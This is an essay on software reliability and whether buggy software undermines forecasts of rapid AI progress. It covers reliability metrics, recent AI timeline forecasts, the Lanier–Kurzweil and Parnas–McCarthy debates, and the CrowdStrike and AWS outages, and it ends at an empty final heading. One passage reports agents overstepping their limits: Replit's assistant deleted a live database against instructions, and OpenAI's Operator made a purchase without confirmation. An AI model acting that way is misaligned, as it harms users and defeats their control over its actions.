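# Software reliability and the credibility of AI forecasts

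## Reliability, capability and the kinds of AI forecast

Software reliability is the degree to which computer programs consistently do what people built them to do. Most people notice it when it is missing, such as when a phone app crashes, an update leaves a laptop unable to start, or a chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer. Meanwhile, researchers, companies and professional forecasters publish forecasts of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI), some of which predict that machines will outdo human experts at nearly all desk work within a few years. Some people conclude that nobody should believe these forecasts, because an industry that cannot keep an app running is unlikely to build such machines soon.

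The unease behind this conclusion is common. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a global study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. The paper also mentions a chatbot run by New York City's government that gave businesses illegal advice. Whether such failures count against a forecast depends on which part of the system failed, how often it fails, and exactly what the forecaster predicted.

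### Faults, failures, capability and reliability

Engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. A fault is a defect in a system, such as a line of code that divides the day's takings by the number of customers without checking that there were any. A failure is the wrong behaviour that the fault produces when something triggers it. In this example, the program crashes on the first day with no customers. A fault can sit in a program for years without causing a failure, so the number of crashes users see depends on how they use the program as well as on how many faults it contains.

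Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. Reliability is how dependably it does what it is meant to do, across repeated runs and changed conditions. A pocket calculator is very reliable but not very capable, since it multiplies four-digit numbers correctly every time but can only do arithmetic. A language model that solves a hard mathematical problem once in ten tries is capable of solving it, provided the solution is a long proof that nobody could find by luck. But a person who gets only one attempt and cannot check the result will probably get a wrong proof.

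Rabanser and colleagues make the same separation, and they divide reliability further, along lines they draw from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

- Consistency: the system behaves the same way when someone runs it again under identical conditions.
- Robustness: it keeps working when conditions change a little. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" and stumbles over "end my plan" lacks this.
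- Predictability: its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.
- Safety, in a narrow sense: when it fails, the damage stays within bounds.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan deliberately keep the plain success rate out of these measures. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, they write that accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability concerns their nature. When forecasters write "80% reliability", by contrast, they usually mean success on 80% of attempts. The ordinary word covers both meanings, and a buyer would want to know both how often a system fails and whether anyone can predict the failures.

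### Programmed software and learned systems

Programmed software follows explicit instructions. A payroll program, for example, contains a line that counts hours beyond forty in a week at one and a half times the normal rate. A person, or perhaps an AI model, wrote that line, and anyone who reads the programming language can find it, work out what happens at exactly forty hours, and change it. If the line is wrong, it is wrong in the same way for every employee who works overtime.

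A learned system gets its behaviour from parameters, which are numbers that developers fit to data. The best-known examples are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers start with a network of arithmetic operations containing billions of parameters. They give it a stretch of text and have it predict the next token (a word or part of one). A training program measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a very large number of these corrections, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, including a legal argument or a computer program. Further training on good answers and on scored attempts at tasks turns it into an assistant.

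The training program is ordinary software that a person can read, but no line in it specifies how the finished model will answer a question about overtime pay, and nobody can open the model, find the number responsible for overtime and correct it. A second difference from ordinary software is that a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it commonly picks among them partly at random. The same question can therefore get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

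Commercial products combine learned systems with programmed software. A chatbot app, for example, runs a learned model inside a good deal of programmed software, such as the login page, the servers and the text box. If the app freezes, the fault is probably in the programmed part, so the freeze is very weak evidence about how well the model reasons. The programmed part can also work correctly while displaying a court case that the model invented.

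### Agents, time horizons and repeated attempts

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. It might search a company's files, edit code, run tests and use the results to choose its next step. Because an agent acts, its errors can do damage before anybody reads its output. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues list, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

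Testers often describe an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may well finish in minutes. The research nonprofit METR publishes the best-known measurements.

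A time horizon means very little without its success rate. In an extreme example, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts AI performance at the end of 2026 on software engineering ("SWE") tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It expects the same models to have a 50% horizon of "years to decades" on these tasks and a 90% horizon nearer to hours or days.

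Two further measures concern what happens when a system attempts one task several times. Pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

Take a model that succeeds on 80% of attempts and give it four. The chance that all four fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0016, so pass@4 is about 99.8%. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, so pass^4 is about 41%. The same model looks close to perfect on one measure and worse than a coin toss on the other. The gap widens with more attempts, and it remains noticeable even for a system that is right 99% of the time:

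| Success rate per attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 0.01% | 65% | practically 0 |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% | over 99.99% | 11% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% | over 99.99% | 90% |

Which of these measures matters depends on whether someone can check the results. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can run the one-in-ten model many times and keep the attempt that works, so pass@k is the useful figure. An airline that lets an agent handle refunds has no such check and needs every customer to get the right answer, which is much closer to what pass^k measures.

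The formulas can mislead when applied to published scores, because a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) usually yields an average over many tasks, and an average of 80% can arise in different ways. One model might have an 80% chance on every task, while another might solve four-fifths of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. The second model's average pass@4 and average pass^4 are both exactly 80%, so extra attempts don't help it. Rabanser and colleagues have a consistency score that distinguishes the two models. For each task they take the success rate *p* over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. The model with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36, and the all-or-nothing model scores 1. A model that failed every task every time would also score 1, so it helps to read the consistency score alongside the success rate.

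### Three kinds of forecast

"Time Until What?", a heading in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi's survey of recent AI forecasts, is the right question to ask of any such forecast. A capability forecast gives a date by which some system will first show an ability. A deployment forecast gives a date by which a system will be dependable enough for people to hand it the work. An impact forecast concerns a change in the economy, in society or in the pace of research. Journalists tend to report all three as "AI will do X by year Y".

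One example of a capability forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records at prediction). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. One question was when an AI model would reach "80% success on software tasks requiring 8 hours or more of human expert effort", as METR measures it. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. All these forecasts could come true even if the model failed one task in five and, because the tasks are test tasks, no company trusted it with a full day's work. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests of this kind favour clearly defined tasks,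 and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. If he is right, a correct capability forecast could still be a poor guide to deployment.

The best-known deployment forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its milestone is the "automated coder". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) defines this as the point at which a company working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers than stop using AIs" for the same work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put his median at mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland put his at mid-2030. Each median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached.

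The wording contains no success rate. It compares a company that has only AI coders with one that has only human coders, and the AI coders could win that comparison while making mistakes no competent engineer would make, if they were fast and cheap enough to compensate. The important measure is the required reliability, the success rate below which a system is not worth using for a given task, and it varies enormously from job to job. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding assistant that occasionally suggests a wrong variable name, which is annoying, with an autonomous agent that runs an industrial plant erratically, which is unacceptable.

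In August the AI Futures Project revised its dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described the new timelines as "slightly shorter" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The forecasts are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would not count as a miss. On that condition, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it would arrive by January 2035.

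AGI forecasts are harder to classify. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", by the standard of 2025. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The availability and cost requirements make a forecast of AGI under this definition close to a deployment forecast. The 90% is the share of tasks in each occupation, although it is easily mistaken for a success rate, which the definition does not specify.

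The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the institute's panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The expert figures therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than 50%. This is approximate, because medians from a group of people do not multiply exactly.

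The same survey included a forecast of AI's impact, measured on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, a total of 70% for being at least as important as electricity. The question did not specify how dependable the systems would have to be, and electricity itself was dangerous and patchy for decades while it spread.

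Impact forecasts about research have moved fastest. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. A company with such AI would be unlikely to still depend on human programmers, so the new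 forecast in effect brings the automated coder forward as well.

Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind this change. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". Zvi, who takes the prospect of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at under 50%, though "not so far under".

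## The argument that buggy software rules out advanced AI soon

Long before anyone had a chatbot to complain about, programmers were citing their own crashing computers as a reason to doubt forecasts of advanced AI. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Deployed software fails often, despite decades of effort to make it dependable.
2. The failures come from complexity itself and not from neglect.
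3. Advanced AI would be more complex than the software in use now.
4. A system that fails in this way cannot be highly capable.
5. So forecasts of advanced AI soon are not credible.

The conclusion in line 5 about what will happen "soon" also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that software will keep improving as slowly as it has so far. If programmers discovered in 2029 how to write dependable software, the four premises would not count against a forecast of advanced AI for 2035.

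The argument is about programmed software. One modern version is based on the errors of AI agents instead, and another on the fact that software is still buggy even though AI now writes so much of it.

### Lanier's version

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, gave the fullest early version of the argument in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He was arguing against colleagues who expected computers to become the "ultra-intelligent masters" of the physical world by about 2020. Their confidence rested on Moore's law, which Lanier described as a doubling of computing speed for a given cost about every year and a half. He accepted the trend in hardware but denied that software was keeping up.

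His example for non-technical readers was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. In about 1990 it took an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, it ran overnight. He gave several causes. A problem twice as large usually takes much more than twice as long to solve. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and in his laptop the disks had grown faster than the connections to them. Large programs fill up with legacy code, old code that newer code has to fit around, and programmers in a hurry make the code harder for later programmers to work with.

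The cause he stressed most was brittleness, by which he meant that software "breaks before it bends". A bicycle with a slightly bent wheel still works, but a program with one wrong character may not run at all.

Lanier then turned to AI. If computers are to design their own successors, somebody has to write the program that starts the process, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that humans could write it. He wrote that if the last half century of software was any guide to the next, computers would not turn into "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers". He expected "a planet of helpdesks" instead, with almost everyone employed to keep computers running. He also joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the robots.

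Lanier saw that the argument depended almost entirely on premise 2. He asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes, or whether the difficulty is intrinsic to software. He leaned towards the second view, but claimed only "metaphorical support" for it, from biology. Evolution has never become fast, perhaps because workable changes to a very complex system are hard to find. In every system he looked at, the layer that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a drug, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He thought the same limit would apply to a neural network (the kind of learned system behind today's language models) running on an old operating system.

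The comparison with biology supports at most a late date for advanced AI, because evolution, though slow, did produce human beings. Eric Raymond, a programmer who answered a later Lanier essay in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), denied that software is unusually brittle, since a single mutation in certain genes can wreck a fruit fly's body. As for the layers, developers run very large neural networks on Linux, the operating system Lanier complained about. Linux has remained recognisably the same while the networks have gone from recognising handwritten digits to writing programs, so a fast-changing layer can change a great deal on top of a stable one.

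### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft, made an earlier and more rigorous version of the case for premise 2. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. His resignation was accompanied by eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

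Parnas started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If an engineer puts slightly more weight on a bridge, it bends slightly more. Because this behaviour is continuous, in the mathematical sense, the engineer can test a few loads and calculate what happens at the loads in between. A program's behaviour can change abruptly, so it may be correct for an employee who works 39 hours and one who works 41, but wrong for one who works exactly 40. A large program can also be in far too many different states to test them all. Parnas concluded that even the most competent programmers in the world cannot avoid serious bugs, and that better technology would not remove this difference between software and older engineering.

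But he also blamed neglect, so he had in effect answered "both" to the question Lanier asked fifteen years later. Most programmers, he wrote, could not use even the limited mathematical tools available to them, and military projects had hardly adopted the better methods that academics had proposed years before.

Parnas drew a much narrower conclusion than Lanier. He accepted that much complex software is reliable enough to use, and attributed this to trial and error. People write a program, test it, correct it, release it and correct it again. This was impossible for SDI because nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would be over before anybody could repair a bug. The designers also did not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and the enemy could destroy part of the computer network during the battle. Parnas wrote that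 he could not build such a system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect twenty years of research to change this.

Hardly any of that applies to a language model, because its developers can run it millions of times, see where it goes wrong, train it further and test it again. Parnas's argument applies only to an AI system that has to work the first time, in conditions that nobody can reproduce beforehand.

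The essays' complaint about AI is also about trust. Parnas had seen "outstanding" programs that solved problems once thought to need human intelligence. But he said it was dangerous to build programs by collecting rules of thumb from human experts and adding another rule whenever the program met a case it couldn't handle. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. He returned to the subject in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 2017). A letter about that article, printed in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, describes him as worried both that AI could produce untrustworthy systems and that it could make humans superfluous. If he held both worries, he did not accept premise 4.

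John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought Parnas and his allies were wrong about SDI. In a July 1985 letter, he pointed to the program that AT&T had used to switch American telephones over to electronic exchanges. By his account, it had 50 million lines of code, compared with an estimated 6 to 10 million instructions for SDI, and it worked as soon as engineers turned it on. He added that testers could simulate a battle more demanding than a real one and prove mathematically that parts of the program were correct.

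The telephone example is weaker than the letter suggests. The drafts collected as *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985) say only that the AT&T program is "about" as long as a 10-million-instruction SDI program. They also acknowledge that few programs of that size were in operation, which the letter omits, and that the SDI programs might well prove very demanding, which the letter softens to "likely to be challenging". Unlike an SDI system, the telephone exchanges did not have to work under attack.

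The two men also judged the missile shield by different standards. McCarthy noted in his drafts that a shield need not be perfect to deter an attack. Parnas judged the plan by Reagan's stated aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which a shield that stops only most missiles doesn't achieve. Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, argued that an untrustworthy shield would still leave the country relying on deterrence. They could both have been right about the software. The United States never built the system as Reagan described it, so events did not settle the question.

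### Does complex software have to fail?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition and was already known for forecasting exponential progress, replied to Lanier in 2001 in *One Half an Argument*. It was published by Edge, the website that had carried the manifesto. Kurzweil first argued that mission-critical software works. Programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care rarely fail, and he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software, whereas human pilots had caused crashes.

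This is an attack on premise 2. If some complex programs hardly ever fail, complexity alone cannot explain why others do. Kurzweil was a little unfair to Lanier, though. He quoted Lanier's statement that getting computers to do complex tasks reliably, without crashes or security breaches, is "essentially impossible", but left out the next sentence, in which Lanier allowed that engineers can approximate the goal at great expense. Landing software fits that description rather well. It also has a narrow job that engineers can specify in advance, while nobody can write down everything that a general-purpose AI system should do. Parnas made a similar point in 1985, when he wrote that even good methods need "broad experience with similar systems" to yield reliable software.

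David Wood, a British technologist with a background in mobile phone software, strengthened this objection nine years later. *AI, buggy software, and the Singularity* (Wood, 2010) asked whether buggy software would prevent human-level AI and gave two reasons why it would not. The first was that the quality required of software varies. People who use desktop software grumble about bugs and work around them, so manufacturers release programs that still contain plenty. Where the stakes are higher, companies pay for better software. Parnas had said much the same about release dates, arguing that a company ships when it is finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy its managers.

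If so, the crashes that people see every day are poor evidence for premise 2, because they reflect what customers put up with as well as what programmers can do. An app that freezes once a week may be as reliable as its maker cared to make it. Everybody in the dispute agreed that premise 1 was true, but we can accept it without learning much about how good software could be.

Kurzweil's second point, that old software was worse, bears on premise 1's claim about decades of effort. He invited Lanier to try working for a day on a fifteen-year-old personal computer. He argued that programs felt slow because users kept asking for more functions, which used up each gain in speed. His best example came from speech recognition, his own field. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program had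 a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech.

Lanier had already admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved, and that he was "not being entirely fair". This admission turned out to be important, because learned systems later excelled at both tasks. Still, Kurzweil's figures mostly measure capability. He said that accuracy had "dramatically improved" but gave no error rates, and a program can learn 99,000 more words and still crash just as often. Lanier was complaining about dependability, and Kurzweil offered little evidence of that beyond the aircraft and the hospitals.

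### Would advanced AI be that kind of software?

Kurzweil's most important objection was to the assumption in premise 3 that a more capable machine needs a longer and more tangled program. He wrote that neural networks and other "self-organizing" methods let a designer increase a system's complexity "without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logical systems". The designer writes only the process, which then produces complicated behaviour that the designer could not have predicted in detail.

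Kurzweil supported this with a calculation about the brain. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, and he estimated that removing the repetitions left only 23 million, less than Microsoft Word. The brain that grows from it has about 100 trillion connections. Because the genome is too small to list them, he concluded that it must specify a process that generates them, partly at random, before experience refines them. A machine as complex as a brain might likewise come from a fairly short program.

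This was the best prediction anyone made in the exchange. The people who build a language model write the program that trains it, not its billions of parameters. So the complexity that Parnas and Lanier feared, thousands of hand-written parts that have to fit together, did not grow in proportion to what the machine could do.

Kurzweil was wrong about how AI would develop. His "specific game plan" was to reverse-engineer the brain by scanning it, modelling each of its several hundred regions and combining the models. He thought thirty years was a conservative estimate for the modelling. He said this was not the only way to build human-level AI. But developers built the systems that now write essays and computer programs by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without needing a map of the brain's regions.

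He was also too optimistic about brittleness. A learned system seldom crashes the way a program with a typing error does. It may instead give a fluent but wrong answer, which users may take longer to notice than a crash.

Lanier soon came round to something similar. From about 2002 he promoted what he called phenotropic programming. *Phenotropic Programming?* (Lewis 2018) describes it as a way for the parts of a program to recognise patterns in one another, much as a person recognises a face, instead of exchanging codes that have to match exactly. Lanier hoped this would stop software from being brittle. Pattern recognition was a promising ingredient, but he wanted to use it to connect the parts of ordinary programs, whereas the later advances came from training a single large network to do the task itself.

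In the interview quoted in Sky Lemon's *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, Lanier also predicted that without a new way of making software, programmers would never write programs of more than about 10 million lines, however fast processors became. If McCarthy's figure for the telephone program was even roughly right, AT&T had passed that limit about eighteen years earlier.

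### Can a faulty system be highly capable?

In his second reply, Wood disputed premise 4. He argued that a mind can have defects and still be intelligent, and the human brain is the obvious example. People forget names, misjudge risks and think badly when they are tired, but some can still prove theorems. An AI system could also be intelligent despite its faults, provided that its designers made it tolerant of them.

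George Dyson, a historian of technology, had made a related point in answer to Lanier. As quoted in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000), Dyson recalled that early computers had dependable programs and hardware that might fail at any moment. The mathematician John von Neumann responded with a paper on how to build reliable organisms from unreliable components. Dyson thought bad code on good hardware was an equivalent situation.

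Dyson's comparison shows that unreliable parts need not make an unreliable whole, but it gives no assurance that a particular AI system can get this benefit. A designer can guard against a faulty component by using three of them and taking a majority vote, but this works only if the three tend to fail at different times. Three copies of one program contain the same bug, so they will all fail on the same input. Parnas listed independent failures among the conditions under which he had seen fault-tolerant software succeed.

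Wood's simpler point has held up better. Premise 4 conflates capability with reliability. A model that finds a proof once in ten tries is unreliable, but still useful to anyone with a proof checker. The premise is more plausible for work where a single mistake ruins the result and nobody catches it in time. Paul Beardow raised that worry in a comment on Wood's post. He wrote that an AI system with an internal error might keep running and produce wrong output, and he wondered whether anyone would trust it. His question is about whether people should use the system, which is separate from whether they can build it.

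Lanier's own prediction suffers from the same confusion. Today's coding agents are semi-autonomous engineers on any fair reading, though their uneven performance makes "superintelligent" and "virtuoso" harder to justify. They have progressed this far without anyone first ridding software of bugs.

### How slow is "slow"?

The remaining, unstated assumption is that software will keep improving at its old pace. Kurzweil's third point was that programmers' productivity was also growing exponentially, though more slowly than hardware. He estimated that it doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year. As evidence, he cited his own career, saying that three or four people could now do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people a year or more.

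The anecdote fits the estimate reasonably well. Twelve people working for a year put in 144 person-months, and four people working for three months put in 12, so productivity had risen at least twelvefold. Doubling every six years for 25 years gives about eighteenfold. But the anecdote is one man's recollection of his own teams. And if he was right, so was Lanier's complaint about the gap between hardware and software. Over six years, hardware that doubles annually improves 64-fold, while software productivity doubles.

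Kurzweil had a better argument against extrapolating from the past. He said that people absorbed in today's difficulties suffer from what a colleague called "engineer's pessimism". In the mid-1980s, for example, scientists announced that they would read the whole human genome in fifteen years. Sceptical biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it, and even allowing for better methods they expected the whole job to take centuries. Wood made a similar point by citing Simon Newcomb, the distinguished astronomer who in 1903 dismissed human flight as a problem that man could never cope with.

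Such stories of mistaken sceptics are easy to collect, since people forget the sceptics who were right about a machine that never worked. But the stories do show that a sudden advance can follow slow progress. Lanier left room for one, since he saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun software's problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". The methods for training large neural networks were something of this kind. Faster hardware made them practical, so his opponents were right that hardware would matter a great deal, but it would not have been enough on its own.

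Neither man has been proved wrong about dates. Lanier was right to ridicule the idea of a world-changing takeover by machines in 2020, but Kurzweil had never predicted one. In his reply, Kurzweil gave a slower timetable: hardware equal to a human brain for $1,000 by 2020, the software by around 2030, and machine intelligence dominant by perhaps 2040 or 2050. The hardware prediction is hard to judge because there is no agreed estimate of how much computation a brain performs. The other dates are still to come, and forecasts made in 2026 fall on both sides of 2030.

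### Machines that are too dumb

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, took the unreliability of AI systems as seriously as Lanier did but drew a different lesson. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), he argued that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb. His examples were programs that excelled at one task and were useless at everything else. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not move the pieces on a physical board.

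He wrote that people who see such a performance assume the machine is clever in other ways too, so they trust it where it has no competence. A medical program may then recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) reported a similar view from Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI, who considered basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks the most realistic risks.

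Bundy doubted that human-level AI was near, but not because of bugs. He believed it was possible in principle, but he had lived through too many cycles of hype to expect it soon. He also thought intelligence had too many dimensions for machines to progress along a single scale. His own examples count against premise 4, since Deep Blue was superhuman at chess but incompetent at everything else.

He expected AI to remain a "zoo" of specialised machines, with people directing each task to the right one and stepping in when a machine couldn't handle it. He underestimated how general AI would become. A single language model can now draft a contract, explain a proof and write a program, which is far broader than anything on his list. His warning about misplaced trust has held up much better, because people find it harder to tell where a model's competence ends when it sounds equally confident about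 everything.

Bundy's point also undermines Lanier's joke about the Windows crash. Lanier called the faults that drive computer users crazy "the best insurance our species has", which makes sense if a faulty machine stops, but Bundy was thinking of faulty machines that keep running. He had been among the computer scientists who campaigned against SDI, and he feared that a false alarm would start the war the system was supposed to prevent. Missile-warning systems had already reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese, but a person had been there to call off the response. SDI would have had to fire within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene.

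## Why ordinary software fails and what makes it dependable

According to premise 2, complex software fails because it is complex, no matter how careful its makers are. Outsiders seldom learn enough about a failure to tell whether this is true, but companies sometimes publish a detailed account of the cause after the worst outages. Accounts of two large outages, at CrowdStrike in 2024 and at Amazon in 2025, support the premise to different degrees.

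### CrowdStrike and the missing value

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security program crashed more than 8 million Windows computers in July 2024. Falcon watches for signs of an attack, and part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary app crashes, the rest of the computer keeps running, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole machine. The computers crashed again at every restart because Falcon starts very early when the computer boots.

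To react quickly to new kinds of attack, CrowdStrike sends its customers small files of patterns for Falcon to look for, without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new family of patterns introduced in February 2024. The family's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that supplied the values filled in only 20.

Nobody noticed the missing value for five months, because every test and every early pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look it up. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a pattern with a real condition in that field. The company's checking program approved the file, since it was also written for 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the twenty-first item in a list of 20, read memory past the end, and crashed.

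Several well-known precautions would have prevented or limited the outage. A bounds check, which stops a program from reading past the end of a list, is so routine that many programming languages add it automatically. CrowdStrike could also have compared the two field counts when it built the program, or tested each field with a real condition. A staged rollout, which sends an update to a few machines first, would not have removed the fault but would have spared most customers. CrowdStrike adopted all these measures within weeks, and its engineers wrote the field-count check on the day of the outage. The case is poor evidence for premise 2, because complexity did not stop anyone from taking these precautions earlier.

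### Amazon's empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its data centres in northern Virginia had a failure that took about fourteen and a half hours to fix. Among other effects, the failure took down the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address book. The machines behind the address change constantly, so AWS had automated the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program called the Planner, which kept producing new lists of machines, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, which installed them. The copies ran in separate locations so that updates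 would continue if one location failed. They then interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the list in use, started installing it, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer lists, and a faster Enactor installed one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new list with its old one. It had checked the list's age only at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
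4. The fast Enactor, tidying up, deleted very old lists, including the one that the slow Enactor had just put into use.

This left the address record empty, and the automation could not repair it. Engineers restored it by hand after just over two and a half hours, but most of the outage was still to come. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and now began reconnecting. There were so many servers that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart machines selectively. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because its network settings had not yet arrived.

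Programmers have known for decades that the result of a check can go out of date before a program acts on it. The usual remedy is to combine the check and the action in one step that nothing can interrupt. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes a way to find such faults. Amazon's engineers wrote a mathematical model of part of DynamoDB and had a program search through possible sequences of events. The search exposed a fault that took 35 steps to appear, which a tester would be very unlikely to hit by chance.

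Still, this outage supports premise 2 better than CrowdStrike's does. AWS ran three Enactors to make the service more dependable, and the fault could occur only because there was more than one. Naming the missing check after an outage is also much easier than predicting the unlucky combination of delays that will cause it. More modelling would have given AWS a good chance of finding the fault, but AWS would have had to put the same effort into every other part of the system, most of which would never have failed.

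### What very dependable software costs

The Space Shuttle's flight software shows how dependable software can be when the customer spends enough money. Charles Fishman (1996) reported in *They Write the Right Stuff* that the last three versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had just one known error each. About 260 people maintained the software for about $35 million a year, or more than $80 per line. They worked out in great detail what the program should do before anyone wrote code. One change, which let the shuttle use satellite navigation, affected about 6,400 lines and needed 2,500 pages of specification. When someone found an error, the group also looked for the flaw in its methods that had let the error through.

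Mathematical proof can give stronger assurance. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a computer-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. The proof rules out reads past the end of a list, the kind of error that crashed Falcon. While working on the proof, the researchers found 144 faults that earlier testing had missed.

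Writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took another eleven, and the researchers spent about nine more on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. At eleven person-years per 8,700 lines, a proof for a program of 10 million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, because large programs have more interactions between their parts. The original proof also holds only if the hardware, the compiler (which translates the C code for the machine) and a few hundred lines of lower-level code are correct. No proof can show that the specification describes what people want.

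The shuttle's 420,000-line program had one known error, so complexity alone does not make failure unavoidable. This supports Wood's view that everyday crashes largely reflect what customers tolerate. But NASA had a single purpose, could write it down, and was willing to change the program slowly. Nobody has shown that the shuttle's standard is affordable for programs as large and changeable as Amazon's cloud.

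### How much testing can prove

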